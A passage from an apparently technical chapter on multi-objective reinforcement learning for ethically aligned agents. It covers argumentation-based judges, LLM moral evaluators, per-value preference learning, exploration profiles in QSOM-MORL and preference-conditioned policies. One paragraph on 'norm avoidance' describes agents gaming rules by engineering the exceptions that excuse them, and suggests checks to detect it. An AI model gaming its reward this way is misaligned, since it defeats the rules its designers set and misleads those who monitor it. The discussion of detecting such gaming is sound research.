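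AJAR originally merged the judges' rewards, for example by taking their average or their minimum. Chaput noticed that with the minimum, a badly designed graph that never awards more than 0.2 could always give the lowest reward, leaving the agent with no feedback about the other moral values. To fix this, Chaput picked one judge's reward at random, with a probability proportional to one minus the reward. With rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent receives the 0.1 reward 75% of the time.

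An agent that receives the rewards separately does not need this remedy. According to *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, a page of the software's documentation, each judge already turns its graph into a separate number, so a designer only has to skip the merging step. A faulty graph then spoils only one set of Q-values, and a score that never rises above 0.2 is easy to spot. In the version Alcaraz describes, the merged reward also includes the reward for the agent's main task. Without merging, the task reward becomes one more component, and someone has to decide whether to treat it as equal to the moral values.

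Separate rewards also make it easier to change the list of moral values. Arguments in one graph cannot attack arguments in another, so designers can add or remove a judge without revisiting the others. Chaput tested adding judges by starting with affordability alone and switching on another judge every 2,000 steps. Those experiments merged the rewards into one number, so each new judge changed what that number measured. With separate rewards, each existing reward still measures the same thing, although the agent's estimates for it may still shift as its behaviour changes.

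The chapter also tests judges that use logical rules instead of arguments. Under one rule, the environmental sustainability judge approves of buying up to 100 watts from the national grid and disapproves of buying more. Agents that learned from only the affordability judge or only the security of supply judge scored nearly 1, while those that learned from only the inclusiveness judge scored about 0.5. An average score can't show whether inclusiveness is harder to achieve or the rules require something that no behaviour can provide.

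People who aren't programmers can read an argument graph, and a record of which arguments applied explains each reward. But somebody has to write every argument. Alcaraz regards this as a serious limit on scale and proposes an algorithm that extracts arguments from data. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a project that will study how designers who may not be AI experts can use argumentation to build and explain rewards.

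### A language model in place of the judges

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use a language model instead of writing rules. Their system, AMULED, describes the agent's situation in text and asks the model to reason from five moral perspectives in turn: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. For each perspective, the model distributes a total belief of 1 over the available actions, which gives a table with a row for each perspective and a column for each action.

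The agent never receives this table. AMULED measures how far each perspective differs from the others and gives less weight to those that conflict with the rest. It then combines the rows into one number per action, which serves as an extra reward during fine-tuning. This hides disagreement between perspectives, which an agent needs to see if it should notice moral conflicts, because a single dissenting perspective may be the reason to consult a person.

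Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two simple games. In one, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. On the way it should pass five crying babies, to calm them, without waking six sleeping ones. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then went right anyway, even though going up would also have brought it closer to the milk. A hand-written reward worked better in this game. In the other game, a driver has to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic. There the hand-written reward produced many rescues but also many collisions and lane changes, and AMULED balanced the aims better.

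A designer could pass the five rows to the agent separately, but they would not be scores on five moral values. Each perspective gives a verdict on the whole action, so a care ethicist and a consequentialist may both have taken the babies' sleep into account. The beliefs also add up to 1 even if every action is terrible, so they can't show that no action is good enough. For that purpose, it would be better to have the model rate how well each action respects equity, on a scale with fixed examples, and to keep that rating separate.

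### Asking people to compare

People often find it easier to say which of two pieces of behaviour is better than to give either one a score. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such comparisons into a reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours, and e is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's answers as well as possible.

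A grounding is a model of how well behaviour respects one moral value, and learning it requires comparisons that concern that value alone. For example, a person might be asked which of two actions is fairer to the neighbours, regardless of cost. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps such groundings separate from a person's priorities, which it represents as weights. Its algorithms learn from comparisons and from demonstrations of what people do.

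Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If a driver takes a slow road, they may care little about time or a great deal about safety, or the model may be wrong about which road is safe. Knowing the groundings removes some of this ambiguity, because the system then has to infer only the weights. Two people can also agree on which road is safer but disagree about how much safety matters, and a system that stores both judgements in one number can't represent this.

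Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their approach in two simulations. The first was about firefighters, and groundings were especially hard to learn in it. The second was about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The difficulty there was learning the weights, because the moral values were correlated.

### One signal per person

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also learns several rewards from comparisons, but it learns one for each teacher. A teacher is anyone, human or simulated, who says which of two clips of behaviour is better. Each teacher's reward is a weighted mixture of the same hidden components. In the paper's example, two teachers with different priorities judge a robot's speed, jump height and energy use. The agent therefore receives a vector of two numbers, one for each teacher, and neither number stands for speed or energy.

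This keeps disagreements between people visible. In the experiments, agents that averaged the teachers' rewards, or learned one reward from everybody's answers, made little progress. LEMUR learned a set of policies with different compromises and usually came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. But conflicts within one person's judgement remain hidden, because each teacher's single score is a weighted sum, and different combinations of values can produce the same total.

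The two designs are the same if each teacher judges only one moral value. Adikari and colleagues suggest something similar for robots, where any operator can tell whether an object is in the right place but only an expert can judge how stable the grip is. In a smart grid, an energy engineer could judge environmental sustainability and the residents could judge comfort. The teachers would need clear instructions to ignore everything else.

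Most of LEMUR's teachers were computer scripts that answered 3,900 questions each, although 260 were enough for an adequate result in one environment. In a small test with people, two of the paper's authors answered 200 questions each in under half an hour. One wanted a simulated runner to go fast and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement, and the system learned a gait that balanced the two. The test shows that the procedure is feasible, but it gives little evidence of how ordinary users would manage because both participants already knew the task and the method.

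### One question about everything

The simplest alternative is to ask which behaviour is more ethical overall. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this for a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision and has to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gives the correct action under two moral theories. The correct action is always to stay on course under their version of Kantian ethics, and whichever action causes the fewest pedestrian casualties under utilitarianism.

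Two college-age raters with no training in ethics then compared pairs of outcomes and chose the "more ethically appropriate" one. An agent trained on their choices and some fixed safety rewards matched the utilitarian codebook in 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the raters' feedback. Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios, and conclude that it had faithfully learned what the raters admired.

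The agent may have learned a poor reward from two people's inconsistent choices rather than a preference for heroism. It never swerved left, although that was the correct utilitarian action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and Mbrice and colleagues themselves describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because the raters gave only an overall preference between outcomes. Separate questions would have shown whether they chose based on the number of casualties, the risk to the passengers or a reluctance to swerve into anybody.

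### What separate questions cost

Asking about each moral value separately multiplies the work. With five moral values, 3,000 pairs of behaviours require 15,000 answers. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reduce this work by choosing which questions to ask. Their method, OGC-DPO, trains language models on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It treats each pair of responses under each objective as a separate question, so it can collect a judgement on which response is less harmful without also collecting one on which is more helpful.

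Each possible question gets a score:

u = |q − p| · √(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ)

The first factor measures how much the answer should change the model. Here q is the probability that the model being trained prefers the first response, and p is the predicted probability that the annotator will prefer it on this objective. A small separate model for each objective predicts p. Suppose q is 0.8, and p is 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The differences are 0.05 and 0.6, so the question about harmlessness is worth twelve times as much, other things being equal.

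The second factor measures novelty. The vector φ is the direction in which an answer would push the model's parameters, and the matrix V records the directions that earlier questions about the same objective have covered. The factor starts at 1. After one question with a difference of 0.6, it falls to 0.86 for another question in the same direction. Because each objective has its own V, the same pair of responses remains just as novel under the other objectives.

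In each round of the experiments, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs of responses. The method could then get answers to 300 questions about these pairs, for a total of 1,800 over six rounds. The first round's questions were chosen at random because the predictions were not yet reliable. The table compares the method's final average reward with that of the best of three rival methods, which were allowed the same number of answers. The rewards for two objectives are on a different scale from the rest.

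| Objectives | Model | OGC-DPO | Best rival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Qwen3.5-9B | 10.72 ± 0.06 | 9.37 | 1.35 |
| Two | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 8.27 ± 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Two | Gemma-3-4B | 9.66 ± 0.08 | 9.42 ± 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Four | Qwen3.5-9B | 80.01 ± 0.07 | 79.80 ± 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Four | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.70 ± 0.31 | 78.60 ± 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Four | Gemma-3-4B | 75.46 ± 0.33 | 75.22 ± 0.26 | 0.24 |
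| Five | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.55 ± 0.14 | 69.46 ± 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Five | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.67 ± 0.10 | 69.44 ± 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Five | Gemma-3-4B | 67.97 ± 0.05 | 67.92 ± 0.05 | 0.05 |

OGC-DPO has the highest average in all nine rows, but with four or five objectives, only Qwen's gain on four is clearly larger than the spread. The spread comes from evaluating the same trained models three times rather than retraining them, so it probably understates the uncertainty. The method has therefore shown a clear benefit for two objectives and at most a slight one for more. This is a limitation because labelling costs the most when there are many objectives.

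With two objectives, the best competing method for all three models was random selection. The other two methods chose pairs more cleverly but queried every objective for each pair, so they covered half as many pairs. When the number of queries is small, covering more pairs may matter as much as choosing them well.

Some earlier methods discard pairs on which the objectives disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. Vu and colleagues tested this by excluding such pairs from selection, and average reward fell in all nine settings. When the pairs were not excluded, they made up about half or more of OGC-DPO's selections with two objectives and 58% to 80% with five. The formula leads to these selections because, if the predictions for two objectives are 0.9 and 0.1, any value of q is at least 0.4 from one of them, so at least one question about the pair always has a substantial first factor.

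Only some disagreements between objectives are useful. In one pair, both responses refuse to help build a phishing website, but one also offers advice on collecting data legitimately. That response is far more helpful and slightly less harmless, so the model can learn about the trade-off from this pair. In another pair, two refusals end in the same sentence, and the objectives give different rankings only because of small differences in wording. For an agent that respects several moral values, cases where those values conflict most need labels, but a designer should check that the behaviours really differ.

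Reward models supplied the answers in these experiments and also graded the results, with GPT-4o as an additional judge, so no people took part. Every answer counts equally toward the budget, but a person who has read two long responses can probably judge them on a second objective quickly. If so, it would be fairer to count pairs than answers, and the savings would be smaller.

### Faults in the signals and how to find them

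Scores on different moral values may not be comparable. In the equity example, two reasonable formulas gave the same conduct 0.33 and 0.67, so a designer who used one formula for equity and the other for affordability would have favoured affordability without meaning to. When rewards are learned from comparisons, their scale reflects how consistently people answer, not how much the moral value matters to them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the rewards for two behaviours differ by 2.9 if people prefer one 95% of the time, and by 0.4 if they prefer it 60% of the time. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the model's predictions.

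To check the signals' scales, a designer can use every signal to score the same reference behaviours, including doing nothing and the best and worst known conduct for each moral value. Dividing each score by the gap between worst and best expresses it as a share of what is attainable, the form that acceptance thresholds also require. The designer should repeat the check during training because one of AJAR's five formulas divides by the largest number of arguments that have applied at once so far. As that number grows, the same conduct can earn a lower reward.

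Two signals can also measure the same thing. In the smart grid, environmental sustainability and affordability may both penalise buying from the national grid. If two of three equally weighted signals are effectively identical, what they measure gets two thirds of the total weight. Duplicates don't affect Pareto dominance or the lowest score, but they distort weighted sums. They also make people's weights harder to infer from behaviour, because when two scores always move together, their weights affect behaviour only through their sum.

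Two scores that are highly correlated across many recorded actions may be measuring the same moral value, but they may also correlate because two different values favor the same actions. A short route, for example, can be both cheap and clean. The designer should test the scores on actions where they ought to differ, such as buying cheap electricity from a coal plant. If the scores still rise and fall together, one signal is redundant or badly built.

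The third fault is a signal that captures only part of its moral value. For example, a judge that looks only at the current step approves of the hoarding building's gift without accounting for the earlier hoarding. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* notes that such a building's rewards would alternate between low and high (e.g. 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), and that the record of arguments would show why. The designer can then add an argument that attacks the praise for giving.

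Excuses also need monitoring. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that game the rules, sometimes by bringing about the exception themselves. In the equity graph, an agent could let its building run short for a few steps so that it can consume freely afterwards. If an excuse applies much more often after training than before, the agent may be producing it. The basic check for a learned reward is whether it predicts comparisons held out from training. This only covers behaviour similar to the training examples, so people should also judge the trained agent's highest-scoring actions on the one moral value the reward is meant to represent.

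The hardest fault to find is a moral value missing from the list, because it has no score to check. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list that others have compiled, and describe separate methods for compiling one, such as workshops with the people affected and analysis of what they write. An omission might show up later, as it may have with the Ethical Decision Head. If its raters really did admire self-sacrifice, they were applying a standard missing from the codebook, which produced a large gap between their choices and the prescribed ones.

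The overall question is therefore still worth asking on a small sample, alongside the separate ones. The designer can then look for weights that make the separate scores predict the overall answers. A poor fit may only mean that a weighted sum is too simple. But if people prefer action B overall even though action A scores higher on every listed moral value, no set of weights can produce that preference. Either the scores are wrong or people care about something missing from the list, and the designer should ask them what it is.

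## Exploring before anyone has said which value matters more

An agent that receives a separate reward for each moral value has to find actions worth choosing between before anyone has set priorities among those values, because a person cannot choose an action the agent has never tried. Ordinary exploration methods don't suit this task, since they rely on knowing whether one result is better than another.

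### Why ordinary exploration breaks down

Chaput's agents learn with an algorithm called QSOM, which combines Q-learning with two self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a fixed number of typical examples that shift gradually towards the data. One map holds typical situations, and the other holds typical actions, each made up of six quantities of energy. The agent picks a stored action, changes its quantities slightly at random and carries out the result. If this variation turns out better than expected, the agent moves the stored action towards it. With a single reward, the test is:

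r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) > Q(s, a)

The left side is the value that Q-learning takes from the new experience, and the right side is the Q-value of the stored action.

With per-value feedback, the agent compares two lists of numbers, with one number for each moral value. Suppose it expected [0.5, 0.5] and the variation gave [0.7, 0.4]. Whether this is an improvement depends on priorities that nobody has set. If the agent kept only variations that dominate the stored action, it would reject every trade-off.

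The agent could also search with one set of weights, such as equal ones. It would then discard any variation of an action that lowers the average, even one that does far better on equity and worse on everything else. A user who cares mostly about equity would never see that variation. Chaput and colleagues considered asking users for their weights in advance but rejected the idea, because lay users would not understand the weights and would have to foresee every context in which their priorities might differ.

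### The learning phase of QSOM-MORL

QSOM-MORL, the multi-objective version of the algorithm, has two phases. In the learning phase, which Chaput calls the bootstrap phase, the agent explores in a simulation, and the rewards it receives along the way don't matter. In the deployment phase, it stops exploring and uses what it has learned to detect dilemmas and consult its user.

The learning phase runs several searches side by side, each with its own exploration profile. A profile's weights decide which variations to keep. For the four moral values of the smart grid, Chaput uses five profiles. One is even, with a weight of 0.25 on each moral value. Each of the others puts 0.9 on one moral value and about 0.033 on each of the remaining three. A separate learning agent runs each profile, with its own two maps and its own table of Q-values, and repeats these steps:

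1. It observes the eleven measurements and finds the closest typical situation.
2. It picks the stored action that it has tried least often in that situation.
3. It varies the six quantities at random and carries out the result.
4. It receives one reward for each moral value.
5. It uses the profile's weights to decide whether the variation was an improvement, and if so moves the stored action towards it.
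6. It updates the Q-value for each moral value.

The update in step 6 is:

Q(s, a, k) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, k) + α · (rₖ + γ · Q(s′, a*, k))

Here k is the moral value, rₖ is its reward, and a* is the action in the new situation with the highest weighted sum under the profile's weights. The same a* is used for every moral value. For example, if the new situation has two actions with Q-values [0.9, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.8], taking the maximum for each moral value separately would give [0.9, 0.8], which neither action provides. Under a profile with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a* is the first action, because its weighted sum is 0.83 and the second's is 0.44, so the Q-values used are [0.9, 0.2].

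As *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* emphasises, the profiles never choose what the deployed agent does. But their weights do affect the Q-values, which estimate what happens if the agent keeps acting as the profile would. For an action found by the affordability profile, the estimate assumes that the agent will keep prioritising affordability. The deployed agent compares actions from all the profiles, so two Q-values may differ partly because they assume different future behaviour. The problem is smaller when the discount factor is low.

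Chaput ran one simulation of this phase for the thesis. The five exploring agents shared a neighbourhood with 26 ordinary agents (20 households, five offices and a school), which learned from a single reward. The profiles therefore learned in conditions similar to deployment, where many buildings draw on the same energy.

### Which variations the agent keeps

To decide whether a variation is an improvement, the agent multiplies each list in the original test by the profile's weights and adds up the results:

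ρ · r + γ · max (ρ · Q(s′, a′)) > ρ · Q(s, a)

Here ρ is the profile's list of weights, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The table shows an example that ignores future reward. The stored action has Q-values of [0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3].

| Result | Profile favouring the first moral value | Even profile |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action: [0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3] | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| Variation: [0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4] | 0.76, keep | 0.5, keep |
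| Variation: [0.75, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4] | 0.715, reject | 0.4875, keep |
| Variation: [1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] | 0.91, keep | 0.325, reject |

The first variation shows why the small weights are not zero. It improves three moral values and leaves the favoured one at 0.8, so with weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 the score would not change. The last two variations show why one profile is not enough, since each profile keeps an action that the other rejects.

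With such small weights, gains on the other moral values can make up for only a small loss on the favoured one. Chaput says they cannot make up for a loss, which is only approximately true. A variation that scored [0.79, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4] would pass, with a weighted sum of 0.751 against 0.75. Even if the three other scores rose from 0.3 to 1, they would make up for a loss of less than 0.08 on the favoured moral value.

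Luck is a bigger concern, because the test compares one new experience with an estimate built from many. An unusually good outcome can therefore move a stored action in the wrong direction.

### Trying every action equally often

Suppose an agent has tried one action many times and reliably estimates it at [0.8, 0.7]. It has tried another only once and estimates it at [1, 0.3]. Neither dominates the other, so the user seems to have a choice to make. But the single try may have been lucky. If the second action is really worth [0.75, 0.3], the first is better on both moral values, and asking the user would waste their time. The user's answer would also be of little use later, because the estimates would change. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, since an action that was unlucky on its only try can look dominated, and the agent may never ask the user about it.

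Ordinary exploration makes such mistakes likely because it favours actions that already look good. Chaput first had the agent choose actions at random, expecting it to try each one about equally often. The counts still differed too much, especially in the situations the agent visited most. Chaput then had the agent always take the action it had tried least often in the current situation, so the counts within any situation can differ by at most one.

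| Rule | Standard deviation of tries within a situation: average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.4 | 0.7 to 6.6 |
| Least tried first | 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |

A final adjustment breaks ties at random, because otherwise the actions at the top of the list would always get the spare tries.

The rule makes comparisons fairer but doesn't guarantee good estimates. One of Chaput's experiments used 144 typical situations, and the 2023 paper used nine actions per profile. Together these make 1,296 combinations, so 10,000 steps allow fewer than eight tries of each on average. Rare situations get fewer still, because the agent can't choose which situations arise. The stored actions also change during learning, so an early try may have tested a noticeably different action from the one the user eventually sees. A designer should therefore check how many times each action was tried and how much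 the results varied, as well as whether the actions were tried equally often.

The rule also makes the agent take bad actions as often as good ones. This only wastes computing time in a simulation, but it would be hard to justify in occupied homes.

### How well the search worked

Chaput and colleagues tested whether the learned actions could serve different priorities. After 10,000 learning steps, they drew 20 sets of weights uniformly at random. For each set, they ran an agent for another 10,000 steps that always took the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values from any profile. They used weights only for this test, since users of QSOM-MORL choose between actions instead.

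The agents' average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, showed trade-offs between moral values. One agent scored about 0.8 on both well-being and affordability, among the highest results, but had the lowest equity score of any agent, about 0.4. All 20 agents scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. Chaput and colleagues say that every policy came close to a perfect score on at least one moral value, but this overstates the results of the agent whose best scores were about 0.8.

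A low priority is unlikely to explain the low sustainability scores, because on average two or three of 20 random sets of weights give sustainability more than half the total weight. Either the search missed good actions or the judge's rules make a higher score impossible. A designer could find out which by training an agent on the sustainability reward alone. A score well above 0.2 would mean that the search had missed good actions.

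Chaput and colleagues also report two standard measures. One is hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that at least one policy matches or beats, measured from a reference point, here zero on every moral value. With two moral values and two policies scoring (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), each policy covers an area of 0.32. The areas overlap by 0.16, so the hypervolume is 0.48. For the smart grid it was 0.103. Chaput and colleagues consider this low and take it as a sign that exploration could improve. Most of the shortfall comes from sustainability. If no policy scores above 0.2 on one moral value, the hypervolume cannot exceed 0.2, even with perfect scores on the other three.

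Sparsity measures the gaps between policies. It is calculated by sorting the scores on each moral value, squaring the differences between neighbours, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of policies minus one. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better. The result was 0.023, equivalent to gaps of about 0.08 on each moral value, and Chaput and colleagues conclude that the Pareto front has no gaps.

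That conclusion is too strong, because sparsity is also low when all the policies behave alike. The sustainability scores, for example, add almost nothing to sparsity because they are all near 0.2. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of the problem. In three video games, agents that ignored the user's weights had a sparsity of 0.0006 or less, which counts as better than the 0.007 to 0.023 of agents that received the weights.

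Chaput and colleagues warn that both measures depend heavily on the weights used. Twenty random sets of weights also have only about an 8% chance of including one that puts more than 0.9 on a single moral value, so the test provides little evidence about users with extreme priorities, for whom the specialised profiles would matter most.

### Gaps between profiles and frozen actions

The five profiles search for actions that are good on average or very good on one moral value. None looks specifically for actions that do well on both equity and well-being at the expense of the other two. Covering every combination of moral values would take 15 profiles for four values and 1,023 for ten, whereas Chaput's scheme needs five and eleven.

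More profiles of the same kind might not find every compromise either, because they all use weighted sums, which can favour extremes over a balanced action whatever the weights are. This problem affects QSOM-MORL less than a method that keeps only the best action for each set of weights, because each profile stores several actions and the user can see any that no other action dominates. But when a stored action is a good compromise, the test may still move it towards an extreme.

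*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* suggests replacing the fixed profiles with curiosity, a reward for exploring unfamiliar regions. The agent could start from weights similar to the present ones, then move to another region and leave it early if everything there is dominated. Chaput has not tested this.

The second limitation is that the agent stops learning when deployment begins. Freezing the actions keeps the comparison between them fair, but the agent can't adapt if the neighbourhood gets a new power source or a designer corrects the equity judge. One remedy is to repeat the learning phase regularly. This requires a simulation that stays close to reality, and the agent keeps its outdated behaviour until the next round. The other is to keep learning during deployment. The agent would then have tried some actions many more times than others, so the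 interface would have to show users how uncertain each estimate is.

### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A designer can replace the five separate searches by training a single neural network that receives the weights along with the situation. In the usual procedure, as De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe it, each training run draws new weights at random, and the network learns to act well under them. In the version they tested, one part of the network predicts the long-run reward for each objective separately, and the training procedure applies the weights only when it adjusts the policy. Afterwards, a user can enter any weights, including combinations between Chaput's profiles, and the agent changes its behaviour without retraining.

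In one demonstration, an agent played Tetris for 1,000 steps. For the first half, its weights were 0.5 for dropping pieces quickly, 0.5 for clearing several lines in combination, and 0 for rotating pieces. Then all the weight went to rotation, and after a short delay the agent rotated pieces much more often.

An agent that accepts weights doesn't always follow them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and checked whether raising the weight on an objective raised its reward. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a snake game, the correlation was 0.96 for the reward connected with death but −0.66 for the one connected with corpses, so raising the weight on the corpse reward tended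 to reduce that reward. In a team battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.06.

Hypervolume did not reveal these failures. In two of the three games, it was highest for an agent that was trained on a single combined reward and ignored the weights entirely. For an ethical agent, a negative correlation would mean that a user who asked for more equity got less. A designer should therefore check each moral value separately, and Chaput and colleagues could apply the same check to their 20 random sets of weights. A correlation near zero is not always a fault, since the reward may already be at its maximum.

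According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common failure of such policies is collapse, in which different weights lead to similar behaviour. The paper proposes keeping the learning signals for each objective separate until late in the update and adding a training term that encourages diversity. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a more specific cause in some methods, which relabel past experience as if the user had requested the trade-off that the agent actually produced. If a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, relabeling replaces every request made during that run with the same narrow trade-off, and the policy ends up training on few others.

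Changing the rule that combines the objectives can also help with gaps. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use a smoothed version of a rule that focuses on the objective furthest from its ideal. They prove that each set of preferences then has exactly one best combination of long-run rewards, and that this combination changes only slightly when the preferences change slightly. A designer who adjusts the preferences in small steps should therefore avoid the sudden jumps that weighted sums can produce. The proof covers problems small enough to represent in a table and excludes preferences at the extremes.

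These policies still need someone to supply weights, a requirement QSOM-MORL is designed to avoid. A designer could combine the two approaches by entering a hundred sets of weights, collecting the actions the policy proposes, and showing the user those that remain after comparison. The video game experiments don't show how well that would work.

### What it costs to cover every weighting

Covering every possible set of weights sounds much more expensive than learning for one. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, proves that the extra cost can be surprisingly small. The number of samples needed in the worst case is, apart from constants and some logarithmic factors:

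(S · A · H³ / ε²) · min{S, log(em)}

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and m the number of objectives. H is 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, and ε is the largest error allowed in the long-run reward. The constant e is about 2.718. The factor log(em) is 1 for one objective, 2.4 for four and 3.3 for ten, so going from four moral values to ten requires about 40% more samples. The closest earlier guarantee grew in proportion to the number of objectives, so the same increase would require 150% more.

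The amount of exploration needed grows slowly because the consequences of an action don't depend on anyone's priorities. If the agent buys electricity at noon, the effect on the battery and the grid is the same whichever moral value the user puts first. Wang's method therefore needs no exploration profiles. It tries every action in every situation equally often, builds a model of what tends to happen next, and calculates a policy once somebody supplies the weights. Equal sampling resembles Chaput's rule of trying the least-tried action first, though Chaput's agents can only even out tries among the actions within a situation.

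The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite.
- The agent already knows the reward for every action in every situation, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A simulator can start from any situation and show the result of any action.
- The chances of moving from one situation to another stay fixed.
- Priorities take the form of a weighted sum.

The smart grid meets few of these conditions. Its measurements are continuous, although the maps reduce them to a finite number. Its agents must wait for rare situations, and each agent's surroundings change as its neighbours learn. A user who insists on a minimum level of equity has preferences that are not a weighted sum. The theorem also leaves out the work of obtaining the rewards, which still grows with every moral value that people have to judge.

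The number of samples needed can be large even if adding objectives increases it only by a small factor. With 144 situations, nine actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 1 out of a possible 10, the formula gives about 1.3 million samples for one objective and 3.1 million for four, leaving out constant factors. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary problem may need far fewer samples, but they suggest that the estimates shouldn't be assumed accurate after 10,000 steps.

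Some researchers prefer not to explore every trade-off. Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, in a paper on learning a user's priorities interactively, note that exploring them all can take a lot of resources, and they question the user while the agent explores. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the example of internal radiotherapy, where clinicians aim to cover more than 95% of a tumour but must keep the dose to the bladder below a strict limit. They consider exploring the whole Pareto front too demanding, both for computers and for the people who would have to compare the options.

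Whether the agent should explore or ask people first depends on whether trials or people's attention is scarcer. Asking early avoids trials of trade-offs that nobody wants, but the agent may ask about differences that later turn out to be noise. In the smart grid, people's attention is scarcer than simulated steps, so it makes sense to explore first.

### Adapting when preferences change

Separate phases for learning and use don't help an agent that has to start work immediately while its user's preferences keep changing. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a commuter in a self-driving car who normally insists on comfort but needs speed in an emergency. The agent faces a series of preferences without knowing what comes next or how long the series will be. It is limited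 to one network of fixed size, so it can't store a new policy for each preference.

The preferences need not be weighted sums. Any rule will do if it gives each combination of rewards a score between 0 and 1, and never lowers the score when a reward improves. The method turns this rule into a mask for the network:

1. It rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal intervals. Two objectives with three intervals each give nine cells.
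2. It calculates the average score in each cell.
3. It arranges these averages to match the connections in a layer of the network, and fills any spare places with ones.
4. It multiplies the strength of each connection by the corresponding number.

Similar preferences produce similar masks, so they use many of the same connections and can share what the agent has learned, while very different preferences use different connections and interfere less. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A layer with 128 × 128 connections has room for eleven intervals per objective when there are four moral values, but only two when there are ten, so the mask could then distinguish little more than high from low.

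Deschamps and colleagues added the mask to an existing method, EUPG, which learns from the user's score for each complete run. They compared it with two standard techniques to reduce forgetting. EWC discourages large changes to connections that mattered for earlier tasks, and XdG switches off a different part of the network for each task. The table shows the average score at the end of training across many randomly generated preferences.

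| Environment | Objectives | EUPG alone | With EWC | With XdG | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.420 | not tested | not tested | 0.460 |
| Four Room | 3 | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree Navigation | 6 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

The mask did best in the first three environments and by a wide margin in Four Room, where the agent collects shapes while crossing a grid. In Fruit Tree Navigation, which has the most objectives, every method failed. The agents settled on one solution for the first preference and hardly changed it for the 19 that followed. EWC scored higher only because it happened to settle on a better solution.

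The usual measures did not make it obvious that the agents had stopped adapting. The measure of how well learning carries over to future preferences was positive for all four methods. Deschamps and colleagues found a better sign in the scores on the randomly generated preferences. The final score was almost the same as the average over all of training. If these scores stay flat while the user's preferences change, the agent has probably stopped responding to those preferences.

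Deschamps has since tackled the exponential growth in a doctoral thesis co-supervised by Chaput. For users who care about every single outcome, its summary describes more compact ways of estimating a user's score that grow only with the square of the number of objectives. Li, Chen and colleagues' *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* addresses a different kind of change, where the objectives themselves vary during the agent's lifetime. In the smart grid, this would mean adding or removing a moral value.

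Continual adaptation does not replace QSOM-MORL's learning phase, because an agent that consults its user about a particular choice needs several alternatives, with estimates reliable enough to compare. The masked network produces only one way of behaving at a time, and it needs the user's preferences stated as a complete rule before it can act on them.

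## Deciding which situations to refer to a human

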